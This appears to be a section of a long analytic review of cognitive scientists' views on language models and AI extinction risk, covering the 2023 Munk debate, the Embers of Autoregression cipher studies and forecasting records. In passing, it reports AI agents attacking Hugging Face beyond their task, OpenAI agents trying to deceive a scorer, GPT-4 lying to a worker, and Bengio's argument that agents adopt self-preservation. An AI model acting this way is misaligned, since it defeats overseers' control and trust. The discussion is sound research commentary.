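Nobody seems to have measured print's effect on the variety of writing in a comparable way, but it seems to have had two opposite effects. In 1490 the printer William Caxton complained that English people could not agree whether to say "egges" or "eyren". Print helped settle such differences over the following centuries, but it also gave readers many more books to choose from.

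There is some data on search. Evans reported in 2008 that as journals went online, scientists cited fewer and more recent articles. Vincent Larivière and colleagues replied the next year that citations had been growing less concentrated. Adding a language model to search seems to have broadened people's reading. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Microsoft's Bing added a chatbot in February 2023, Bing users began to open books 26.3% more often, and to open newer and less-cited papers, compared with people arriving from Google.

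However, language models may make writing more alike. *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (Chayka, 2025) describes an experiment in which students wrote essays unaided, with Google, or with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT essays on each topic varied least. The experiment had only 54 participants, so this result is far from conclusive, but it is plausible because people who use a search engine still write the sentences themselves.

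### Whether a focus on agents would have missed it

Farrell and colleagues argue that questions about uniformity "do not come into focus" when people treat models as agents. The argument has some merit, because someone worried about a model's goals will examine what one system does in one conversation. A suggestion can look harmless there even if it makes millions of essays alike. The effect is visible only across a population, which is what social scientists usually study.

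Still, researchers could find this effect without the cultural framing. Computer scientists were already worrying about "algorithmic monoculture", for example when many employers screen applicants with the same software. Much of the experimental work came from researchers who study creativity or business. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the effect to fixation, the well-known tendency of people to stay close to an example they have seen, regardless of its source.

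The evidence therefore supports treating language models as cultural technologies when choosing what to study, but it does very little to show whether they are agents, because an agent such as a popular teacher can also make a generation of pupils write alike. None of these studies tried to test whether a model steers people towards a particular outcome across different topics and prompts or only passes on its habits. A study would have to show this to favour one account over the other.

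Evans now distinguishes less sharply between cultural technologies and agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) still call AI a cultural and social technology rather than a humanlike mind. But they also describe a model as "a new actor" that changes the culture researchers use it to measure, which they expect will make cultural change harder to predict.

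## The 2023 dispute over extinction risk and what each sceptic concluded

In 2023 the risk claim, that worry about superintelligent agents distracts from the real dangers of AI, became part of a public dispute over whether AI could wipe out humanity. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and by June many leading researchers and several heads of AI companies had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Mitchell, Marcus and Gopnik all thought language models lacked something essential to human intelligence, but they drew different conclusions about the danger. Mitchell argued in a public debate that AI was not an existential threat. Marcus urged the US Senate to regulate AI because it was unreliable, and Gopnik thought people were preparing for the wrong problems.

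### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate in Toronto on the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). An existential threat here meant the end of human civilisation or a collapse from which it could never recover.

Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark supported the motion. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who studies AI, had helped lead a call for a pause in AI development. Mitchell and Yann LeCun opposed the motion. LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta. A week earlier, Taylor (2023) had reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun considered an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

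Mitchell's view predated ChatGPT. Mitchell (2019) wrote in a newspaper article that speculation about superintelligence could not be a basis for policy. In February 2021, she debated a similar motion with the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

In Toronto, Mitchell considered three ways that AI might destroy humanity. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, outlines her opening statement. She dismissed a malevolent superintelligence as unrealistic for the foreseeable future. The second scenario was a well-meaning machine that misunderstands its instructions, such as one that is told to fix the climate and kills the people who are warming it. Mitchell called this the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence". She argued that a machine smarter than people in every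 way would understand that people who want a stable climate also want to live.

The remaining possibility was that a group of people would use AI to kill everyone else. In an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, Mitchell called this "the only plausible one", but she doubted AI would add much to the danger. Terrorists can already find out how to make weapons, and an attack would still have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. She drew on her work on complex systems, which can be fragile but also resilient.

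She also told The Hub that current systems "have no agency of their own" and don't want anything. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out of websites, and lied to him by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had guided the model throughout. The person suggested using a worker from the website TaskRabbit and typed everything in, because GPT-4 could not access the web.

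Mitchell's opponents had a good reply to the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. A machine could fully understand what people want and still not act on it. Tegmark came close to saying this when he argued that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse for the world, though a commenter on one summary of the debate thought the reply should have been made more clearly. Evidence from 2026 supports it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face often noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Mitchell had accepted part of the point before the debate. Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI* reports that she saw a potentially serious risk in systems that reach their goals in ways their programmers neither anticipated nor wanted. But she expected truly intelligent systems to pick up common sense and ethics, because people would build them to be useful and so would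 "socialise" them.

Bengio argued that a machine might resist control without any malice. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system survives, so a capable agent may adopt self-preservation as a subgoal and then try to control whatever threatens its survival, including people. He added that it is very hard to specify what people intend, so the original goal is likely to be slightly wrong.

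### Two different cases against the motion

LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun treated AI safety as an engineering problem, and told The Hub that worrying about human-level AI in 2023 was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them gradually. He thought such machines would have no urge to dominate unless somebody built it in. He said that baboons and chimpanzees have that urge because they evolved in hierarchies, and that orangutans lack it.

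He was harsher than Mitchell about the language models of the time. He told The Hub that they would be "intrinsically unsafe" if somebody could scale them up to human-level intelligence. He didn't believe scaling would achieve this, and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. The bet runs until June 2028, but as of December 2026 the leading systems still have language models at their core.

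*Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary, observes that Mitchell's case depended on superhuman AI being far off, which LeCun did not seem to believe. Rapid progress therefore weakens her case more than his. His case depends on developers refusing to use systems they cannot make safe. He told The Hub that if people found they couldn't build safe AI, they would not build it, just as they gave up nuclear-powered cars. The commentary quotes Bengio's answer that anyone who proposes a solution to a safety problem accepts "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed."

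### The audience votes

Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, gives the most detailed account of the votes, although he strongly favoured Bengio and Tegmark. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The electronic voting failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. The result was 64% for the motion and 36% against. Munk Debates awards the win to the side that gains support, so Mitchell and LeCun won even though most voters still disagreed with them.

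The result is very weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. If 500 people had voted each time, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points, as large as the change. People who answered the email may also have differed from those who didn't. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but this is the net change, so more people may have switched, in both directions.

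The motion was also so broad that the two sides could nearly agree about the facts. Tegmark said that he and Bengio were only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". In von Wendt's account, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, and LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at about one in 100 million. Von Wendt also gave Bengio's estimate as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in a comment, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI rather than catastrophe and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

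### Marcus and unreliable machines

Marcus had signed the open letter that Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published in March 2023. It called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some of the other signatories feared that AI would soon outsmart humanity, whereas Marcus had written a year earlier that deep learning was hitting a wall. He told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but "the spirit is right".

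Marcus's reason was almost the opposite of theirs. In an essay from around the same time, he distinguished between the risk from superintelligent machines and the risk from "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely used and connected to other systems. A program doesn't need to be intelligent to give a depressed person terrible advice or help a propagandist produce thousands of false news stories. A less reliable program may do more damage when millions of people depend on it.

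On 16 May 2023, Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He compared current systems to bulls in a china shop. When a senator asked for specific reforms, he proposed a safety review before any wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, and an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them. He also wanted public money for research into safer AI. He did not dismiss the longer-term danger. *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI* records his warning that there were "more genies yet to come from more bottles". He said that machines could not yet improve themselves and that "we might not ever want to go there."

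Tegmark also used the FDA as his model when he spoke to The Hub. He and Marcus therefore asked for much the same law, although Marcus thought language models were a dead end and Tegmark thought they might soon surpass humanity. Marcus's argument for regulation would still hold if his forecasts were wrong, since a more capable system needs a safety review at least as much as a less capable one.

### The golem, the soup and the child

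Gopnik objects to the golem story that people tell about AI. As she tells it, the story is about a superintelligent agent that will probably turn out bad. At a Los Angeles event that the John Templeton Foundation described, she called this agent "a smarter nerd than the smart nerds in Silicon Valley." Many of her listeners wrote or produced films, and some had worked on science fiction about AI. She offered them the stone soup story instead because it draws attention to the villagers who supplied the ingredients and to what the travellers owe them.

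The golem is a better warning than Gopnik allows. In many versions it is an obedient servant with no ambitions. In one folktale, someone tells it to fetch water and it keeps doing so until the house floods. Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, warned in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* that machines may do what people literally ask for rather than what they want. That danger doesn't require a machine with ambitions of its own, so a person can accept Gopnik's account of language models and still worry about it.

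Gopnik does not rule out artificial agents either. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), published in The Humanist Review, a magazine from Microsoft's AI division, follows the stories of the golem and the soup with a third, about a digital child. Gopnik has also pointed to Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people spend years raising digital creatures because there is no quicker way to give them experience.

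Her reasoning comes from research on childhood. Young children can explore freely and make many mistakes because adults feed and protect them. A machine that explored the world by itself and revised its ideas would need similar protection while it learned. It would also develop goals that its makers had not chosen, as children do. Parents have always faced this problem, because they can pass on values but cannot dictate them, and each generation changes some of what it receives. On this view, making a true agent safe would be more like bringing up a child than programming a computer.

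Care may not work on a machine as it does on a child, because children are born with a need for affection and a tendency to learn from those who look after them. Bengio told The Hub that developers may reproduce people's intellectual abilities without "all of the guardrails that evolution has put in us." A well-raised machine could then understand its carers' values without sharing them. Companies also have little reason to spend twenty years raising one system when they can train another in months and copy it thousands of times. If Gopnik is right, future agents may be harder to build than many people expect, but they could still be unsafe.

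| Sceptic | Main doubt about language models | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | They lack people's experience of the world | Disinformation, bias and misplaced trust | Regulation that rests on evidence |
| LeCun | They cannot reason or plan well and are hard to control | Misuse, which better AI can counter | New designs, tested step by step |
| Marcus | They are unreliable on unfamiliar cases | Wide use of unreliable systems | Review before release, then monitoring |
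| Gopnik | They pass on knowledge but do not explore | Misinformation and concentrated power | Laws on liability, payment and monopoly |

### From "not an agent" to "not an extinction risk"

Mitchell and Gopnik both move from a claim about what language models are to a claim about how dangerous AI is. Neither sets the argument out formally, but it has roughly this structure:

1. Language models have no goals of their own.
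2. A system without goals will not try to take power from people.
3. Language models will therefore not cause human extinction.
4. AI research and development is therefore not an existential threat.

The conclusion about language models doesn't follow, because a system can do harm without trying to take power. Only one of the three routes to extinction that Tegmark described to The Hub involves a machine with the wrong goal. In another, a person with the wrong goal uses an obedient machine. The third is competition, in which companies that let AI make decisions may beat those that don't, and armies with AI generals may beat armies without them, until people no longer control or contribute anything important. This could happen even if no machine has that goal. Mitchell answered the last two points by arguing that society is resilient and that AI would not become capable and independent enough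 to replace people. Those are forecasts rather than appeals to the lack of agency, and her studies of abstraction bear only indirectly on the second.

The premise also leaves out the AI agents that engineers build from language models. Mitchell's opponents raised this in the debate, replying that simple software around a chatbot could give it goals, and that it might then deceive people to achieve them. Mitchell was right that a person had typed each step in the CAPTCHA story. But by July 2026 hundreds of agents could attack another company's systems with no person guiding them, so the human involvement that reassured her in 2023 reflected the software of that year.

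The last step, from language models to AI research in general, is the weakest. The motion set no date, and researchers aim to build things that do not exist yet. Bengio agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself, but he worried about what would happen once researchers supplied the missing abilities, which he thought could take a few years or several decades. Mitchell told The Hub that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. Her answer was reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with calling the risk from AI research negligible, unless that claim covers only the near future.

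Concluding from an argument like this that the risk is negligible requires great confidence. Suppose someone is 90% sure that language models will not lead to dangerous agents, 90% sure that society can withstand misuse, and 90% sure that people will not gradually hand over control. If these judgments are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance of extinction would be much lower, since most mistakes would be survivable, but an argument with this much uncertainty can't support an estimate as low as one in 100 million.

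Mitchell's best reply is that the other side's estimates have even less support. Similar predictions about superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s were wrong. She compared restricting AI because of unfounded fears to restricting vaccines for the same reason, since people would lose real benefits in medicine, science and education. She is also right that extinction is an extreme outcome. The July break-in, in which nobody died, is very weak evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

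Past failures are much less reassuring when the technology has changed. Tegmark pointed out to The Hub that only three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought machines were decades from mastering language. Mitchell's appeal to failed predictions would have been just as convincing in 2020, when it would have led people to underestimate the progress that followed.

### The costs of misdirected attention

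The distraction argument does not depend entirely on extinction being impossible. Politicians have limited time, and attention to imaginary machines leaves less of it for fraud, bias or monopoly. Gopnik told the Templeton Foundation's reporter that anyone who wants to open a hot-dog stand has to comply with all sorts of regulations, and that AI needs the same kind of boring legislation.

Mitchell added that fear can be profitable, telling The Hub that it is "great marketing" to call a product powerful enough to destroy humanity. If politicians believe this, they may let the companies that make the strongest claims write the rules, or decide that only those companies can be trusted with the technology. The person close to DOGE who expected artificial general intelligence to make fired experts unnecessary shows another way that a myth about AI can give people power. These are good reasons to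 question companies' motives, but they are less relevant to Bengio, who had no AI product to sell and said he had changed his mind only in the previous few months.

Many researchers outside cognitive science have made the distraction argument more cautiously. Four of them, in a Noema essay, urged people to concentrate on real challenges, but granted that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was "not an impossibility" and that misuse of ordinary AI could cause massive loss of life. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on urgent risks while making sure they understand the existential one. This cautious form is more defensible than Mitchell's position because the right amount of attention depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and worrying about it would hardly be a distraction if Tegmark's 10% were correct.

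In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the argument by showing different news headlines about AI to a total of 10,800 people. Headlines about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The study measured opinions just after people had read a headline, so it can't show how legislators spend their time. But it does count against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time.

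Later government policy also casts some doubt on the distraction argument. According to Brookings, policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025. Much of their attention went to investment, such as the €109 billion that President Macron announced for France, rather than to the harms that worry Gopnik and Mitchell. Commercial competition may draw more of politicians' attention away from those harms than fear of extinction does.

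Playing down AI can misdirect attention too. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that left-wing writers in the US have dismissed language models as elaborate autocomplete, and so have had little to say about regulating them or preparing for their effects on jobs. It cites an article in the magazine n+1 that predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, weeks before three companies released much better models. Gopnik doesn't play down AI's effects in this way, but readers can easily take "it only passes on what people already know" to mean "it doesn't matter much", and those who do have less reason to support the laws she wants.

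### What they have said in 2026

Gopnik's public position has changed least. She was still telling the golem and stone soup stories on a podcast in May 2025, according to Metacast's *What if AI is not actually intelligent?* (2025), and she told them again in Los Angeles. The Humanist Review presents her essay of 15 July 2026 as an explanation of what AI "still can't do". The essay probably does not take the Hugging Face break-in into account, since it appeared within days of it.

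Mitchell still objects to talk of scheming machines, but the dangers she emphasises have shifted a little. When The Hub's interviewer asked her in 2023 whether people might gradually hand their decisions over to AI, she said she saw no evidence of this. In March 2026 she told Riley that many old worries about AI had come true, and mentioned Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had warned since the 1960s that people would trust computers too much and give up control to them "in very harmful ways". This is closer to Tegmark's fear of a gradual loss of control than anything she said in Toronto, though he expects people to hand over control because the machines will be better, while she worries that they will do it because they wrongly believe the machines are better. She also took the wide disagreement among experts as a sign of "how uncertain things are", which is more cautious than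 calling the risk negligible.

LeCun acted on his belief that language models are the wrong design by leaving Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models. Riley also mentions a recent paper LeCun co-wrote, which argues that human intelligence is more specialised than people think. Marcus slightly revised his view of what AI can do, allowing in October 2026 that OpenAI's mathematical system might be a real step towards general intelligence. He had less to revise about risk than the others, because his view of safety never depended on the models staying weak.

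## What training in cognitive science qualifies someone to judge

Gopnik, Mitchell and Marcus all drew on the study of minds when judging how dangerous AI is. Their training gives them good methods for finding out what a language model can do. It is much less clear that this training helps anyone predict how quickly models will improve or how people will use them.

### Methods for minds that cannot explain themselves

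In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to, and Hans failed. He had been watching for small movements that questioners made when he reached the right number. Pfungst's test is a control condition, which removes one possible explanation and keeps everything else the same. Researchers did much the same with BERT when they removed words that gave away the answers from its test.

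Psychologists also know how to study subjects who cannot describe their own thinking. A baby cannot say whether two patterns differ, so researchers measure how long the baby pays attention to each, as Marcus did. Language models can describe their reasoning, but the description may be wrong. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one.

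A third habit is to separate competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A child may understand that each object gets one number and still count wrongly because she loses her place. The distinction is easy to abuse, because an admirer of a model can blame every failure on performance and a sceptic can deny competence after every success. The distinction is useful only when someone tests it, as Webb and colleagues did by letting GPT-4 use a program to count letters.

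These methods are not exclusive to cognitive scientists. Machine-learning researchers also use control conditions, and they can run tests that no psychologist can run with a child, such as asking a model the same question a thousand times with no memory carried over between attempts.

### Predicting mistakes from the training objective

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the best example of what cognitive science can add. Shalizi uses the title phrase for the traces of next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues argued that researchers should study a language model as biologists study an animal, by asking what problem shaped it. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, hide thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on hidden food.

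Pretraining shapes a language model to predict text from the internet, so McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has only one correct solution, which can be found by applying a simple rule.

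Their prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The second term on the right, how likely a message is as a piece of English, matters only if the model decodes imperfectly and so leaves several candidates open. If it decoded perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong message.

In one test sentence, people's names were "chanted" for security reasons. GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed", which differs by one letter and makes more sense. Suppose "changed" is 50 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence, but the coded letters fit "chanted" 20 times as well as they fit "changed". The odds then favour the wrong word by 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1. If the model decoded more precisely, so that the letters fitted "chanted" 1,000 times as well, the odds would favour the right word by 20 to 1.

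GPT-4 was asked to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the solution was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Accuracy also depended on the size of the shift. People on web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and textbooks often mention that Julius Caesar used a shift of three. GPT-4 got 82% of ordinary sentences right with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two, whereas a person who can shift letters by one place and by three can also shift them by two.

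GPT-4 had the same trouble with other pairs of tasks that are about equally complicated but not equally common on the internet.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | Use the first letters | 76% | Use the second letters | 3% |
| Calculate with a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
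| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

McCoy and colleagues tested whether sorting backwards is simply harder by having GPT-4 sort numbers, which are commonly listed in both directions in text. The model scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so the direction itself was not the problem.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to five models. Claude 3 could decode some of the rare shifts, which suggests it had learned a more general method, but it still did especially well with a shift of 13. Several models also counted lists of words more accurately when the answer was a multiple of ten, because people write "30" more often than "29".

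McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the tasks. They accept that likelihood affects people too (a tired reader might take "chanted" for "changed"), but they suspect that people are less sensitive to it than language models are. That is plausible for the shift of two but remains a guess for the other tasks.

### The same cipher on a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a harder test of the theory. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason in steps, and McCoy and colleagues had published their predictions a year before it existed. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that on the cipher with a shift of 13, o1 solved 92% of the messages with the most likely solutions and 47% of those with the least likely ones.

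The gap in performance between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared with o1. When making words from letters, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. The gap returned on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i". o1 also did more reasoning on some rare versions even when it got them right, as a person might on an unfamiliar problem.

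These results fit the theory well because McCoy and colleagues had predicted only that some tasks would be harder for language models than others. They wrote that they were not saying the models "can't do X". Anyone who concluded from GPT-4's 3% score that language models cannot make a word from second letters would have been wrong within about a year. o1 is now more than two years old, so the pattern may have faded further.

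The same reasoning applies to newer training methods. If developers reward a model for passing automatic checks, a researcher should look for behaviour aimed at the checker rather than at the task. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they spent days trying to deceive a scorer. What McCoy and colleagues call the teleological approach would have given researchers good reason to look for such behaviour, but it would not have let them foresee an attack on another company.

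Training in cognitive science also doesn't qualify someone to predict when models will improve. Knowing which tasks are harder for a model is not enough to predict how much computing power companies will buy, which training methods engineers will invent or how soon a weakness will matter less. Psychologists also have no special knowledge of whether a power grid could survive a cyberattack. They are better placed to judge how people will respond to the systems, including whether people will trust a fluent machine too much.

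### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Cognitive scientists disagree with one another about AI at least as much as they disagree with engineers. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, of Radboud University, think companies have no realistic prospect of building human-like AI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation, but argues that engineers cannot reproduce human thinking by training a system on data about human behaviour, because finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of time.

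They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, below a certain size, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, n measures how complex the situations are, and ε(n) is a small margin. The program therefore only has to act like a person slightly more often than chance.

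The proof relies on a puzzle that another researcher had already shown to be intractable, meaning the time needed to solve it grows too fast for any computer. Someone receives data with a promise that either a short program predicts them perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance, and must say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method on the data and checking whether the resulting program beat chance, so no such method can exist.

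Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks like a mind in casual tests but differs from people in a vast number of situations. They think psychologists who treat such systems as models of the mind will get a distorted picture of human thought. Radboud University quotes van Rooij's more recent warning that researchers cannot rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

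Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The data in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of a code designed to look random. Human behaviour is much more orderly; chess players, for instance, make moves that the rules allow. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew, but Dr. Ingenia needs to learn only one. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would rule out computers learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which they have done since 2012.

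This objection is convincing. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible, and someone may yet find a better proof that it is impossible. But we could learn little about danger from even a sound proof, because it would concern machines that behave like people, and a system does not have to behave like a person to prove the Riemann hypothesis or break into a company's servers.

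Guest's later work is closer to Gopnik's. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) defines AI as a relationship in which an object appears to do some of a person's mental work. Her examples include the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced the people who used to wake workers by knocking on their windows. Like Gopnik, she shifts attention from the machine to the people around it. But Gopnik uses language models in her research on the mind, while van Rooij and Guest are much more doubtful about doing so.

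### Language models as models of the mind

Many of their colleagues take the opposite view. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which Wilka Carvalho co-wrote, urges researchers to build models that can handle the problems people and animals face outside the laboratory, and then to work out how those models do it. Carvalho's co-author makes the case more briefly in *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, arguing that large amounts of varied experience can change how a system learns and generalises, so a result from a toy problem may not hold at a larger scale. For example, the failure of Marcus's network for copying binary numbers did not carry over to transformers.

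In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues put this approach into practice with a model called Centaur. They further trained one of Meta's language models on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted other participants' choices better than psychologists' own specialised models did in almost every experiment. Critics found that it could also recall a string of 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. A model can evidently predict people's choices without working as people do, and van Rooij and Guest's warning is strongest on this point.

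### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology. In the 1980s he worked with the psychologist David Rumelhart on backpropagation, the method developers still use to adjust a network's parameters. He believes that a system cannot predict text really well without understanding it, and that human understanding works in much the same way. He thinks language models are a kind of mind, while Gopnik, who also knows a great deal about how minds learn, compares them to libraries.

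Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. One of his main reasons comes from computing rather than psychology. Identical copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it by combining their parameters, while people have to pass on what they know in speech or writing. Like Bengio, he also expects capable systems to seek control.

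Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. He has admitted that his predictions about jobs were wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), a column on the conservative website Townhall. This is only a weak reason to be careful with his figure for extinction. He was wrong about radiologists partly because their work involves more than reading scans, and that has little to do with whether people could control a machine more intelligent than they are.

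### Forecasting records by profession

Comparing many people's forecasts with what happened is a better way to find out whether a discipline improves judgment. Todd (2026) did this for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

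The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

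Todd's comparison covers a short period in which progress was unusually fast. If progress generally beats expectations, people who tend to predict fast progress will look good on nearly every question, so 20 correct forecasts may be little better evidence of skill than one. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one group's median forecasts were mostly good. The group expected a score of 40% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Its one large error was to underestimate the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points.

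The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent comparison between groups. Its panel answered in April and May 2026. One question was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take a human expert.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
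| Longest such task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year of artificial general intelligence, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |

Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes. The superforecasters now expected slightly faster progress than the experts did, whereas Todd had found the opposite, so a group's past errors may be a poor guide to its future ones. To count as general intelligence, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals on most of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

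None of these comparisons reports results for cognitive scientists as a separate group. The institute combines their answers with those of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It could separate them, as it did in a study that compared 69 economists with 52 experts from AI industry and policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Marcus's forecasts were better about lasting faults than about the pace of progress, but he is one person, and a similar study with 70 developmental psychologists would be far more informative than the records of a few famous individuals. Without such a study, we can't tell from this evidence whether training in cognitive science makes people better or worse at predicting AI.

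### Human yardsticks and famous sceptics

Cognitive scientists may be biased towards treating human thought as the only standard. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests designed for people mostly show what models and people have in common. Such tests can make a model look too human, because there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones, and nobody designed the tests to catch mistakes only a model would make. GPT-4 could pass law exams while failing to shift letters by two places in the alphabet.

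The same standard can also make a model look too weak. A psychologist who finds that a system solves problems in an unfamiliar way may conclude that it does not really solve them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for a related mistake, in which researchers compare animals with an exaggerated idea of what people can do. The stricter tests of abstraction that lacked a human score could lead to the same mistake.

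Fame is another source of bias, because debate organisers need someone to oppose the motion and journalists want a critic to balance a company's claims. Suppose one cognitive scientist in ten is a firm sceptic about AI, and sceptics are five times as likely as their colleagues to be invited. Sceptics would then make up about 36% of the guests. Gopnik, Mitchell and Marcus are serious researchers, but the public knows their views on AI partly because they disagree with the industry. Neither they nor Hinton, who is even better known, can be taken as representative of their field.

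AI developers have matching biases. They usually judge models by benchmarks, often ones they have trained the models to do well on. They also tend to name a program's parts after human abilities, which makes it easy to believe the program has those abilities. Mitchell repeated an old warning about such "wishful mnemonics" in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and urged AI researchers to work more closely with the other sciences of intelligence. People who expect little from AI seldom join AI companies, and employees often own shares in the company they work for.

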